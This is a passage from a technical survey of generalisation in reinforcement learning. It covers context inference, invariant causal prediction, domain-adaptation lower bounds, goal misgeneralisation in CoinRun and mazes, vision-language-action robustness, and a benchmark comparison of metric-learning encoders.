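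Amago receives no context either, yet it scores 0.73 on both groups, so memory can largely make up for the missing context, although Amago also has many more parameters than the other agents. Concatenating an inferred context scores almost as well as concatenating the true one, so the early steps, before the agent has inferred the context, lower the average score over a whole episode only slightly in these tasks.

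The shared hypernetwork outperforms agents that receive the true context. On contexts outside the training range, it scores 11.5% higher than concatenation and 4.6% higher than the Decision Adapter. Ablations suggest that the lead comes from sharing the hypernetwork, normalising the encoder's inputs and outputs, and randomly masking its inputs during training. Better knowledge of the context cannot explain the lead, because the other agents are given the true context.

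Benad and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for preferring hypernetworks. A standard network with concatenated inputs computes a function made of flat pieces, so it cannot exactly reproduce the product c·s over a continuous range of c and s. A network whose weights depend on c can. But a motor that only runs forwards or backwards does not need the full product. If s never exceeds M in size, then

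|s + M·c| − M

equals s when c is 1 and −s when c is −1, and a standard network can compute an absolute value with two units. Concatenation can therefore represent a sign flip exactly once c is known, which fits its score of 0.74. The more plausible advantage of hypernetworks is that they cope better with noisy estimates of c, as Benad and colleagues also argue.

Benad and colleagues found that returns were higher with the shared hypernetwork than in simpler versions of the method, even though z carried less information about the context. In a task where both the mass of an object and the direction of its motor were unknown, the encoder kept the two directions apart and gave different masses similar features. They explain the benefit with a bound on the variance of the policy's training updates, which is at most a constant plus a multiple of how widely z is spread. Merging the two motor directions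 would also reduce the spread but would badly hurt performance, so the bound is an argument for compression only if the encoder keeps the directions apart.

The compression worked because mass made little difference to the right action in the range Benad and colleagues tested. If a later task made mass important, the policy would have to rely on whatever information about mass remained in z. They also warn that their approach may be less effective when the context changes the reward.

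### When the rules stay the same

A change of context can also cause failure when the agent should carry on as before. In *Before We Adapt*, a study of agents that face a sequence of changing environments, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two kinds of world model in one room of a simple grid world and tested them in three others. The rules were the same in every room, so "forward" always moved the agent one cell unless something blocked it. After 100,000 training steps, they froze the models and measured how well the models predicted the next step, with six runs for each combination of model and observation. They did not measure returns, so the results do not show how much the agents' behaviour would have suffered.

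The models' errors depended heavily on their inputs. Models given the agent's direction and its coordinates on the whole map made larger errors in the other rooms, especially as the coordinates moved further outside the training range. Errors stayed much more stable for models given the direction and the distances to the nearest obstacles. Models given both the coordinates and the distances fell in between, although they had all the information the distance-only models had. As with the distractors in CartPole, an extra input that was harmless in training hurt performance when it shifted.

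The rooms also differed in layout, so for a cleaner test Mesbah and Wu moved the training room 26 or 39 cells across the map without changing anything inside it. The models that saw only direction and coordinates again became less accurate, while those that saw distances remained considerably more stable. Learning alone did not remove the dependence on coordinates. TD-MPC, one of the two methods, makes predictions in a feature space it learns, and simple classifiers that could identify the agent's direction from those features in the training room did not always work elsewhere.

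Mesbah and Wu call the distance input an optimistic reference, because they designed it to be less sensitive to such moves. The input is safe only when location does not matter. If one of two identically shaped rooms had an icy floor, both rooms would produce the same distances, and the agent would have to infer the ice from how it slid.

They suggest that an agent could use a rise in prediction error to detect a change of context. In their experiments, though, the coordinate-based models' error rose when the room had only moved. An agent that took every such rise as a sign of new rules would start relearning how to walk forward after such a move.

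## Can the training environments show which features will matter?

Mesbah and Wu trained their models in a single room, so the data contained no evidence that coordinates could change while the rules stayed the same. A second room elsewhere on the map would have provided it. Researchers who want an encoder to discard features rely on such evidence, because an agent can work out which features affect the reward by comparing training environments, if they differ enough. Those who prefer to keep every feature doubt that the training environments will happen to differ in the right ways.

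### Finding the causes of reward

The most precise argument that training environments can show which features will matter comes from causal inference. In 2016 Peters and colleagues introduced invariant causal prediction, which looks for the causes of a quantity by comparing data from several environments. The causes predict the quantity in the same way in every environment, whereas a feature that only correlates with it may predict it well in one environment and badly in another. The method tests every set of variables and accepts a set if its predictions hold equally well in all environments. It then returns only the variables that belong to every accepted set.

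*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to reinforcement learning. Its environments share hidden states, dynamics and a reward function, and differ only in what the agent observes, as when someone moves a robot's sensors or changes the lighting. Zhang and colleagues assume that each observation reveals the hidden state, that variables affect only the current reward and the next step's variables, and that each environment results from an intervention on one variable. An appendix adds that this variable must not be a causal ancestor of the reward, because otherwise the environments would differ in dynamics that matter to the task.

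Under these assumptions, they prove that the ancestors of the reward form a bisimulation in every environment. The algorithm therefore finds the causes of the reward, then the causes of those causes, and stops when no new variables appear. It handles only linear relationships, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### A spurious feature in two pairs of environments

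In an invented example of this comparison, jumping earns a reward exactly when an obstacle is close, and the floor is either blue or grey. The table gives the share of situations in which jumping earns a reward, for two separate pairs of training environments.

| Situations | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Close obstacle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blue floor | 90% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

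An agent trained only in A could do fairly well by jumping whenever the floor is blue. Adding B rules this out because the link between blue floors and reward changes, while the link between close obstacles and reward does not. The gap alone and the gap with floor colour both pass the test. The method returns the gap because it is the only variable in both sets.

In C and D the floor is blue whenever the obstacle is close and grey otherwise. Floor colour alone now passes the test, and so does the gap alone, so no variable belongs to every accepted set and the method returns nothing. More episodes from C and D would not change this result. A statistician can accept an empty answer, but an agent has to act, and its network will learn to use the gap, the colour or some mixture of the two.

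The gap also has to vary between environments. If half the obstacles were close in both A and B, jumping would be rewarded equally often in both, so the empty set of variables would pass the method's test and the method would again select no variables. A designer can avoid this by starting the agent at different distances, which doesn't change the dynamics.

Training cannot show whether a variable matters if that variable never changes. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues show that adding such a variable to the true causes gives a set that is valid in every training environment but may fail when the variable changes in a test environment. The method can also drop a variable that later matters. If every training obstacle is red, the gap alone passes every test, so the method drops colour, even if the agent must later strike green obstacles. That case falls outside the theory, which assumes that all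 environments share a reward function.

### Learning the causes from images

Pixels do not come labelled as "gap" or "colour", so Zhang, Lyle and colleagues also trained a neural version. One encoder produces the features that all environments share, and another produces the rest. A shared model predicts how the shared features change, separate models for each environment predict the rest, and a decoder rebuilds the next image from both predictions. Meanwhile, a classifier tries to tell from the shared features which environment the image came from. The loss is

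image error + α₁ × reward error − α₂ × H,

where H is the entropy of the classifier's guess, so the encoder benefits from leaving the classifier unsure.

They bound how far the learned model's action values can be from the true ones:

|Q^π(x, a) − Q̄^π(φ(x), a)| ≤ (J_R + γLJ_D) / (1 − γ).

J_R and J_D are the largest errors of the reward and dynamics models, and L is how steeply values can change with the features. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 allows a value error of 1. A worse problem is that the largest errors are taken over all observations, including those from test environments, so the agent cannot measure them in training. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues point out that the accuracy of such models depends on the total number of samples rather than the number of environments, which matters because standard agents have needed thousands of environments. But as C and D show, even many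 samples cannot replace an environment that separates two features.

Their 2020 experiments give the method the variation it needs. In a linear system with three variables, three training environments were enough for it to drop the spurious one, and the resulting predictor had no error when that variable took new values. An ordinary least-squares predictor gave that variable some weight, so its error could be arbitrarily large. For a simulated running robot, the neural version trained on two background colours predicted movement against new colours better than versions trained on one colour or on pooled data. When the camera angle changed instead, its errors in imitating an expert grew, but more slowly than those of the alternatives.

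In the last experiment, they added a spurious input to a cartpole task. The input was a true state variable multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 in the test. They also added slight noise to the true variable, which made the agent more likely to rely on the spurious one. Soft actor-critic trained on both environments generalised badly, and the new method closed much of the gap. Two environments were enough, as in the linear control task of Agarwal and colleagues, because the spurious feature changed between them. None of these tests changes what earns a reward.

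### When matching distributions does harm

The original method needs the gap to vary between environments, but the classifier in the neural version discourages the encoder from storing anything whose distribution varies. Half the obstacles are close in A and 30% are close in B, so a close obstacle comes from A with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. An encoder that stores the gap therefore helps the classifier identify the environment and is penalised. The reward error encourages the encoder to store the gap, so the outcome depends on the weights α₁ and α₂.

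In domain adaptation, a classifier learns from labelled examples in a source domain and unlabelled examples in a target domain. Many methods train an encoder to give the features the same distribution in both domains, in the hope that a classifier that works in the source will also work in the target. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that this matching can fail badly.

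Suppose the source examples are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2, and the target examples are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is right in both domains. An encoder that adds 1 to the source numbers and subtracts 1 from the target numbers gives both sets the same distribution, spread evenly between 0 and 1. But numbers in the upper half now have label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and the lower half has the reverse. Any classifier applied to the encoded numbers is therefore wrong about each number in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

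Some error is also unavoidable whenever the domains contain different proportions of each label. Suppose half the source examples have label 1, compared with 90% of the target examples. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier must output 1 for the same fraction q of examples in each. Its error is at least |q − 0.5| in the source and |q − 0.9| in the target, which add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching:

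ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · (d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T))².

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the source and target, Y stands for labels and Z for features, and d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features. It is loose, since it guarantees only that the total error is at least about 7% in the example where the true minimum is 40%. In the earlier example, where the labels are balanced in both domains, the bound is zero, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), stresses that the bound holds whatever algorithm learns the features.

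Zhao and colleagues saw a matching pattern when they transferred classifiers between three datasets of digit images. Accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source kept rising.

In control, the optimal action can take the place of the label, but only some invariance methods match whole distributions. The neural version of invariant causal prediction does this. Bisimulation and policy similarity match individual states with one another, so one environment can still contain more states of a given kind than another environment does.

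Error rates also predict return poorly. In the coloured jumping task, an optimal run has one jump in 57 states at a red obstacle and none at a green one. If the features had the same distribution in both runs, the two error rates would have to add up to at least 1/57, or about 1.8%. This is a small error, but missing the one jump at a red obstacle ends the episode. Finally, the theorem assumes fixed distributions, but they shift as an agent learns because its policy determines which states it visits.

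### Families with no single best policy

A different negative result limits what any policy can achieve, however it represents its observations. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved it in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, using a family of environments whose best actions are opposed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* to justify aiming for good average performance rather than the best policy in each environment.

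In the simplest such family, the left button gives a reward of 1 in one environment, the right button gives a reward of 1 in the other, and the two environments look the same. If they are equally common, every policy falls short of the best policy for each environment by ½ on average, for the same reason as the colour-blind agent that meets equal numbers of red and green obstacles. The general theorem is that, for some families, every policy has an average shortfall of at least a fixed amount.

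Here the observation doesn't show which environment is active, so no encoder can recover that information, whereas the colour-blind agent's encoder discarded information it had been given. The theorem would not apply if the observation identified the environment, so it is an argument for context or memory rather than against invariance. Ye and colleagues show that an agent can still learn a policy within ε of the best available on average, from a number of training environments that grows with 1/ε².

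Wang and colleagues warn that if someone pools recordings from several environments without labelling their origin, the data look as if they came from one averaged environment. In an example with two contexts and three actions, the recordings come from near-optimal policies, so two of the actions appear only where they work and always seem to earn a reward of 1. A policy trained on the pooled data chooses between those two and earns 0 on average, while the third action would have earned 0.5. The labels would have shown that context matters, but the data collector discards that evidence before training begins.

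Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) proved in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that efficient generalisation can be impossible in the worst case, even when the environments have very similar rewards and dynamics and share an optimal policy. A stronger similarity condition is sufficient for efficient generalisation.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes how training can teach an agent to rely on the wrong source of information even when nothing is hidden from it. In one example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time. With few training zoos, it can learn to read their maps perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would have worked better.

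Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a limited number of training contexts makes the test environment in effect partially observed, because the agent cannot be sure what an unfamiliar image means. In one experiment, an agent had to guess an image's label until it was right. A standard agent repeated its wrong guesses, because a policy that labels every training image correctly never needs a second guess. An agent that ruled out labels it had already tried did better on new images. Generalisation should therefore not depend on the encoder alone, because a policy that can check and correct itself loses less reward when a feature is misleading.

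### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the coin is always at the far right, is the best-known case of training environments that fail to separate two features. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent to get past enemies and obstacles to the coin, its only source of reward. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

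The coin and the end of the level are like the gap and the floor colour in environments C and D. Training included no level in which running right and reaching the coin led to different places. The reward was correct, the coin remained visible on the screen, and nobody trained the agent to ignore coins.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. When that share was just 2%, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably, and a larger share helped further. They compared the results with how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident, a necessary check because the coin is often in the agent's path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%.

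By the replication's figures, an agent that ignores the coin loses about 45% of the reward in levels with random coins. If those are 2% of the training levels, it loses less than 1% of its average reward. Langosco and colleagues' result is encouraging because such a weak incentive was enough. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins elsewhere.

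But the amount of variation needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. Varying the cheese's position over a larger area in training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, including those it didn't need.

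The agent's value estimates were high near the end of the level, and in a comparison of 950 images, showing the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to go right, while the value function, trained on the same levels, had learned to favour the wall.

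### Which feature wins a tie

If the training environments don't distinguish between two features, which one the agent follows depends on the network and the learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had followed colour rather than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found in a larger study that shape tended to guide agents' choices more strongly than colour, the opposite of the earlier result. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, some of them on two goals in sequence, and tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.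 The agents therefore did not behave at random outside training, but a designer could not have learned from the earlier experiment which feature they would follow.

The order of training also affected the agents' preferences. When both goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the feature that was new in the second stage. Preferences from the first stage also persisted when the second stage no longer rewarded them. This is a reason to introduce variation early, since an agent with a successful habit may learn less from levels where that habit fails. Brown and Young offer a way to predict such preferences from an agent's training history, but they don't offer a way to prevent them.

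### Making rare levels count

A more direct remedy is to seek out the levels that separate the intended goal from its substitute. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call these levels "distinguishing" in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Ordinary training maximises average return, but no real training run finds the exact maximum. They prove that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as good enough if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerated shortfall from that maximum. For example, if returns range from 0 to 1 and a shortfall of 0.01 is tolerated, a policy can count as good enough while ignoring the cheese in the 1% of mazes where it is not in the usual corner.

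Their alternative trains the policy to minimise its largest regret. Regret is how much less a policy earns in a level than the best policy for that level, and an adversary chooses the levels where it is greatest. A mouse that ignores the cheese loses little return on average, but its regret may be 1 in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary then gives it such mazes until it learns to go to the cheese. In the idealised case, a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum earns within ε of the best return under any distribution of the available levels.

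This guarantee assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. In the grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomised levels led to misgeneralisation. Existing methods that search for high regret were more robust but still sometimes failed, and more advanced versions failed less often.

The method amplifies evidence already present in the set of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that the designer must be able to train on distinguishing levels and have a reliable reward on them. A level generator that can move the cheese meets the first condition. If a generator produces only red obstacles, no level has positive regret for a colour-blind agent, so the adversary cannot select levels that would teach the agent to use colour.

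The agent in the 2023 *CoinRun* replication instead keeps learning in the test levels, without rewards, and the paper reports that it goes for the coin. This is a form of adaptation because it requires access to the new environment. The agent can learn from unrewarded levels that the coin and the end of the level are now in different places, but not which of the two earns the reward.

### Robots that read instructions

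With recent robot policies, researchers can vary the goal without changing how the scene looks. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup next to the plate", and outputs movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text and adapt it with robot demonstrations.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested several of these models under seven kinds of change, including new camera viewpoints, object layouts and instruction wordings. Modest changes reduced success from 95% to below 30%, and changes to the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position were among the most damaging. Rewording the instructions had little effect, but further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. Rewording cannot affect a policy that ignores its instructions, so robustness to it is not in itself a sign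 of understanding.

A better test also includes instructions that should change the robot's behaviour. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) tests policies with a paraphrase, an instruction from another task, random English words and no instruction. A policy that follows instructions should act the same after a paraphrase but differently after an instruction from another task. If it completes the original task equally well in all four conditions, it is inferring the task from the scene.

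The likely cause is that the demonstrations vary too little. If a scene always appears with the same instruction, the image alone determines the right movements and the words add no information, just as the coin adds none when it is always at the end of the level. Demonstrations that pair one scene with several instructions would make the words necessary.

Moved objects give a clearer example. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that new object layouts lowered its model's success by 21.3 points, to 67.3%. It attributes the drop to the movement network, which had trouble adapting its trajectories to placements outside the training distribution. Across all the *LIBERO-Plus* tests, this model ranked fourth of 14, and the best model, π₀.₅, scored 84.6%. Newer policies therefore cope much better than the worst results of 2025 suggest,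 although these totals include the rewording tests, which a policy can pass without reading the instructions. In August 2026, *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) stated that natural changes of position that leave the task intact were still largely unexplored.

Developers impose invariance when they try to fix the problems with wording. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that its baseline models did react to rewording, but in the wrong way, because they relied on keywords. When "put the cup next to the plate" became "gently place the cup by the side of the dish", a baseline could mistake the target position or confuse the objects. *RobustVLA* therefore trains the policy to produce the same action for different wordings. This is data augmentation applied to language, and it carries the same risk. A person would take "gently" in the second instruction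 as a request to move differently, but a policy trained to treat the two instructions alike learns to disregard it.

The 2026 decoupled model imposes a similar invariance through its design. A planner reduces each instruction to the names of a skill and an object, and the movement network receives only those. Rewording an instruction therefore cannot disrupt the movement network, but the network also cannot respond to any detail the planner leaves out.

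A robot may ignore a word in its instruction because training never made the word matter, or because something removed the word before it reached the policy. Researchers can test which by freezing the model and training a small network to recover the instruction from the features that reach the policy, as Rakelly and colleagues did with the position of the gripper. If the small network succeeds, the policy only needs demonstrations in which the word changes which action is correct. If it fails, the part of the model that lost the word has to change too.

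## What the benchmarks measure and where the gains come from

Most papers on invariance compare the returns of agents trained against distracting backgrounds, without examining the encoder in this way. They credit any improvement to the loss that was meant to remove the distraction, but the agents usually differ in several ways, so something else may have produced the gain. A high return against a new background also doesn't show whether the encoder has dropped information that a later task will need.

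### The comparison of 2025

Luo and colleagues compared five methods against two baselines. The five methods train an encoder to reproduce a behavioural distance, which neither baseline uses. The first baseline, soft actor-critic, trains its encoder only on errors in the action values. The second, DeepMDP, adds a loss for predicting rewards and another, called self-prediction, for predicting the next features.

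Deep Bisimulation for Control keeps both of DeepMDP's prediction losses and adds a metric loss. A normalised version limits the length of the feature vector, the first of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's three remedies. Luo and colleagues left out the other two, intrinsic rewards and inverse dynamics, to focus the comparison on the metric. MICo uses a metric loss without either prediction loss. SimSR measures distance by the angle between features and also uses self-prediction. RAP corrects the estimated reward difference for the randomness of the policy's rewards and uses both prediction losses.

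The 370 task configurations come from the DeepMind Control Suite:

| What the agent observes | Distraction | Tasks × settings | New distractions in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | Random numbers added to the list | 20 × 10 | No |
| State variables | The same, with signal and noise mixed together | 6 × 5 | No |
| Images | None, grey or coloured photographs, grey or coloured videos, random pixels | 14 × 6 | No |
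| Images | Grey or coloured photographs, grey or coloured videos | 14 × 4 | Yes |

In the first row, the agent receives the robot's true positions and velocities along with 2 to 128 random numbers, redrawn at every step. In the second row, a fixed random matrix multiplies the whole list, so every input mixes signal and noise. The matrix is invertible, so the signal can still be recovered. In the image tasks, the background fills between 93% and almost 100% of the pixels.

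### Strong baselines and easy distractions

SimSR earned the highest returns on most state-based tasks, and RAP did so on most image tasks. Deep Bisimulation for Control came last overall. The two baselines, which earlier papers had often left out, did well on both kinds of task. In a smaller 2021 study, Tomar and colleagues similarly found that an agent much like DeepMDP outperformed Deep Bisimulation for Control on six control tasks and some Atari games.

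RAP's success is weak evidence for metric learning. Luo and colleagues ran RAP with the settings in its published code, which give the angle between two feature vectors a weight of one millionth when computing the distance between them. They note that this almost disables metric learning.

SimSR raises a different doubt, because its features cannot match its target distances in general. The distance between its features is based on the cosine of the angle between them, so it is never more than 2, while the upper bound on the target distances in these tasks is 100, 200 or 400, depending on how many times the agent repeats each action. The target distances between states the agent often visits may be far below that bound, but SimSR's returns evidently do not depend on reproducing the metric accurately.

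Grey video backgrounds, the standard test in this line of work, were little harder than a clean background for agents such as soft actor-critic and DeepMDP. Figures in some earlier papers showed coloured backgrounds, but the experiments used grey ones. Random pixels were the hardest background, which surprised Luo and colleagues because that noise has no pattern for an agent to mistake for a signal.

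The choice of tasks can also determine which method looks best. On the image version of "reacher easy", in which an arm has to reach a target, the best method averaged 949 out of 1,000 and the worst 113. On a pole-balancing task, the averages ranged only from 906 to 987. The methods could therefore rank quite differently in a paper with six tasks than in one with 14.

### Self-prediction and layer normalisation

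To find out what separated the good methods from the bad ones, Luo and colleagues chose six state-based tasks and added layer normalisation to each method. This operation replaces each feature zᵢ with

αᵢ(zᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the features for that observation, and αᵢ and βᵢ are learned. It keeps the overall size of the features roughly constant. The table averages their scores over the six tasks, with 32 strong noise inputs.

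| Method | Metric loss | Self-prediction | Without layer normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| Deep Bisimulation for Control | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| The same, normalised version | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

With layer normalisation, DeepMDP matches SimSR even though it uses no metric. The improvement is largest on "finger turn hard", in which a robot finger has to rotate an object to a target angle. Without it, DeepMDP scored 846 under weak noise and 168 under strong noise. Layer normalisation raised the strong-noise score to 926. SimSR gains nothing from layer normalisation, probably because it already rescales its features to a fixed length.

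DeepMDP and Deep Bisimulation for Control share both prediction losses, so the main difference between them is the metric loss, which only the latter has. With layer normalisation, DeepMDP scores 790 and Deep Bisimulation for Control scores 312, so the metric loss appears to lower the score in these tasks. Better tuning might shrink the gap, because Luo and colleagues kept the published settings, which were chosen for image tasks.

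Self-prediction alone is not enough to match soft actor-critic, since DeepMDP scores below it until its features are normalised. But Luo and colleagues tested a simplified SimSR with and without self-prediction, and concluded that this loss was crucial to its success on noisy state-based tasks. A loss less sensitive to outliers and a slowly updated copy of the encoder only modestly improved the normalised version of Deep Bisimulation for Control.

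When a random matrix mixed signal and noise, all seven methods lost a lot of return as the noise grew, even with layer normalisation. DeepMDP and SimSR held up best.

Encoders for image tasks usually contain layer normalisation, and removing it substantially reduced the performance of every method. Earlier papers on metric learning mostly included the layer without measuring what it contributed. Learning a metric also slows training. On images, each update took 1.4 times as long with DeepMDP as with soft actor-critic, and twice as long with Deep Bisimulation for Control.

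### The denoising factor

Return is an indirect measure of whether an encoder removes noise, so Luo and colleagues also measured this directly. They take an observation, keep the task-relevant state and draw new noise. The average distance between the features of the two versions is Pos. The average distance between the features of two observations drawn independently from the agent's experience is Neg. The denoising factor is

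DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

DF lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if new noise does not change the features at all, and 0 if new noise changes them as much as switching to a random observation does.

An ordinary agent's denoising factor does not show what the metric loss contributed, because several losses shape the same encoder. Agents also visit different states, so their scores come from different data. Luo and colleagues therefore trained an isolated encoder. A soft actor-critic agent with its own encoder collects the data, and a second encoder, which does not affect how the agent acts, learns from those data through the metric loss alone. For comparison, they trained other isolated encoders with self-prediction, with both of DeepMDP's prediction losses, or with errors in the action values.

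The metric loss removed some noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. When Luo and colleagues trained one encoder with both, its denoising factor was generally no higher than with self-prediction alone. Adding reward prediction helped little. Layer normalisation greatly improved the encoders trained by prediction but only slightly improved those trained by a metric.

This is the most direct evidence on whether the metric removes noise, and it suggests that most of the benefit came from something other than the metric. It covers six state-based tasks, half of them locomotion, with one base algorithm. It doesn't refute the theory of bisimulation, because none of the five methods computes the exact metric the theory describes.

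### Backgrounds the agent has not seen

In the last group of tests, the agents trained with one set of photographs or videos in the background and were tested with another. All the backgrounds came from clips of people driving, with 817 clips for training and 90 for testing. Each agent saw only four or five of the training clips, about 1,000 frames in total.

With grey videos, even soft actor-critic lost little return when the clips changed, so a metric loss has little room to improve results on this test. Return fell clearly more with coloured videos. The two baselines remained competitive throughout.

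Every method struggled with new photographs. An agent in this test sees a single background photograph throughout training, so its data contain no evidence that the background can change while the task stays the same. Video backgrounds provide that evidence, even with only a few clips. Luo and colleagues give a similar explanation, that still images lack the varied cues videos provide.

### A perfect score for a colour-blind encoder

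All these tests keep the rewards and the robot's dynamics fixed and vary only the noise, if anything. They can show that an encoder removes too little but are poor at showing that it removes too much. The formula for the denoising factor has the same weakness. The argument below is derived from that formula and is not a finding of Luo and colleagues.

Let the task-relevant state consist of two variables, s = (u, v), and let the encoder output u alone. Two observations with the same s also have the same u, so their features are identical and Pos is 0. Two random observations usually differ in u, so Neg is positive. The score is therefore

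DF = (Neg − 0) / (Neg + 0) = 1,

the maximum, although the encoder has lost v completely. The formula averages over random pairs, so it never checks whether states that differ only in v stay apart. The definition of perfect denoising does require this.

Take the coloured jumping task, with gaps of 1 to 10, red or green obstacles, and a dark or light background. Suppose all values are equally likely and independent, colour and background are each coded as 0 or 1, and distance is the sum of absolute differences.

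| Encoder keeps | Pos | Neg | Denoising factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Gap and colour | 0 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Gap, colour and background | 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.79 |

The last encoder keeps all the information the agent needs to jump over red obstacles and strike green ones, but it scores lowest. The first encoder gets a perfect score, but no policy that uses it can succeed on more than half the obstacles.

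In this task the problem would show up in the agent's return, because colour already matters in training. It would not show up if the agent had to jump over every obstacle. Colour then counts as noise, so it is redrawn in the test along with the background. The encoder that keeps gap and colour now has a Pos of 0.5, and its score falls from 1 to 0.77. The encoder that keeps only the gap still scores 1 and can earn the full return, although it will fail as soon as colour matters. The denoising factor therefore penalises the encoder that could adapt.

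A simulator that can show one pose against two backgrounds can also change a single chosen variable. Researchers could therefore report a separate distance between features for pairs that differ only in colour, only in obstacle position, and so on. The colour distance would be zero for a colour-blind encoder. Researchers could also check whether a small network can recover each variable from the frozen features.

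### Separate encoders for the actor and the critic

The information an encoder keeps also depends on which part of the agent uses it. PPO and soft actor-critic both train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future return. When the two share an encoder, its output has to support both tasks.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that sharing features between the actor and critic causes overfitting. They compare two levels of the Procgen game *ninja* that open with the same situation, where the best action is to move right, but have different backgrounds. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and earns a reward of 10 at the end of each. With γ = 0.99, the value of the opening state is about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. The agent cannot see how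 long a level is, so the critic can predict these values only by recognising the level, for instance by its background. If the actor uses the same features, it may learn to depend on the background too.

The actor needs only π∗-sufficiency, so it can treat the two openings alike, while the critic needs Q∗-sufficiency and has to distinguish them.

Raileanu and Fergus gave the actor and the critic separate networks. They cited earlier experiments in which agents with this change alone learned far worse, apparently because the actor relies on the critic's errors to learn useful features. They therefore also trained the actor's network to predict each action's advantage, which is how much more return the action brings than following the current policy. The advantage depends less on how many steps remain than the value does.

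Their full method, IDAAC, adds a classifier that takes the features of two observations from one episode and predicts which came first. The actor's encoder learns to produce features that leave the classifier uncertain about the order, so that they do not reveal how much of the level remains. In 2021 they reported the best generalisation on Procgen at that time, and better results than popular methods on control tasks with distractors.

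The classifier can also push the encoder to discard a variable that matters to the task. In the jumping task, the gap between the agent and the obstacle shrinks as the agent approaches, so of two observations before the jump, the one with the larger gap came first. An encoder that stores the gap helps the classifier and is penalised for it. The gap determines when to jump, but only the actor's other losses push the encoder to keep it.

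### What each encoder keeps

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured what the actor's and critic's encoders store. The experiments trained agents on 200 levels of each of Procgen's 16 games, using PPO and two related algorithms, PPG and DCPG, which periodically also train the actor's encoder to predict values. In the table, Z is the current features, Z′ the next features, L the level, V the future return and A the action. The percentages show how PPO's separate encoders differ from a shared one.

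| What the features reveal | Measure | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | I(Z; L) | −20% | +35% |
| How much return is still to come | I(Z; V) | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one step to the next | I((Z, Z′); A) | +23% | −48% |
| What the next features will be | I(Z; Z′) | −96% | +324% |

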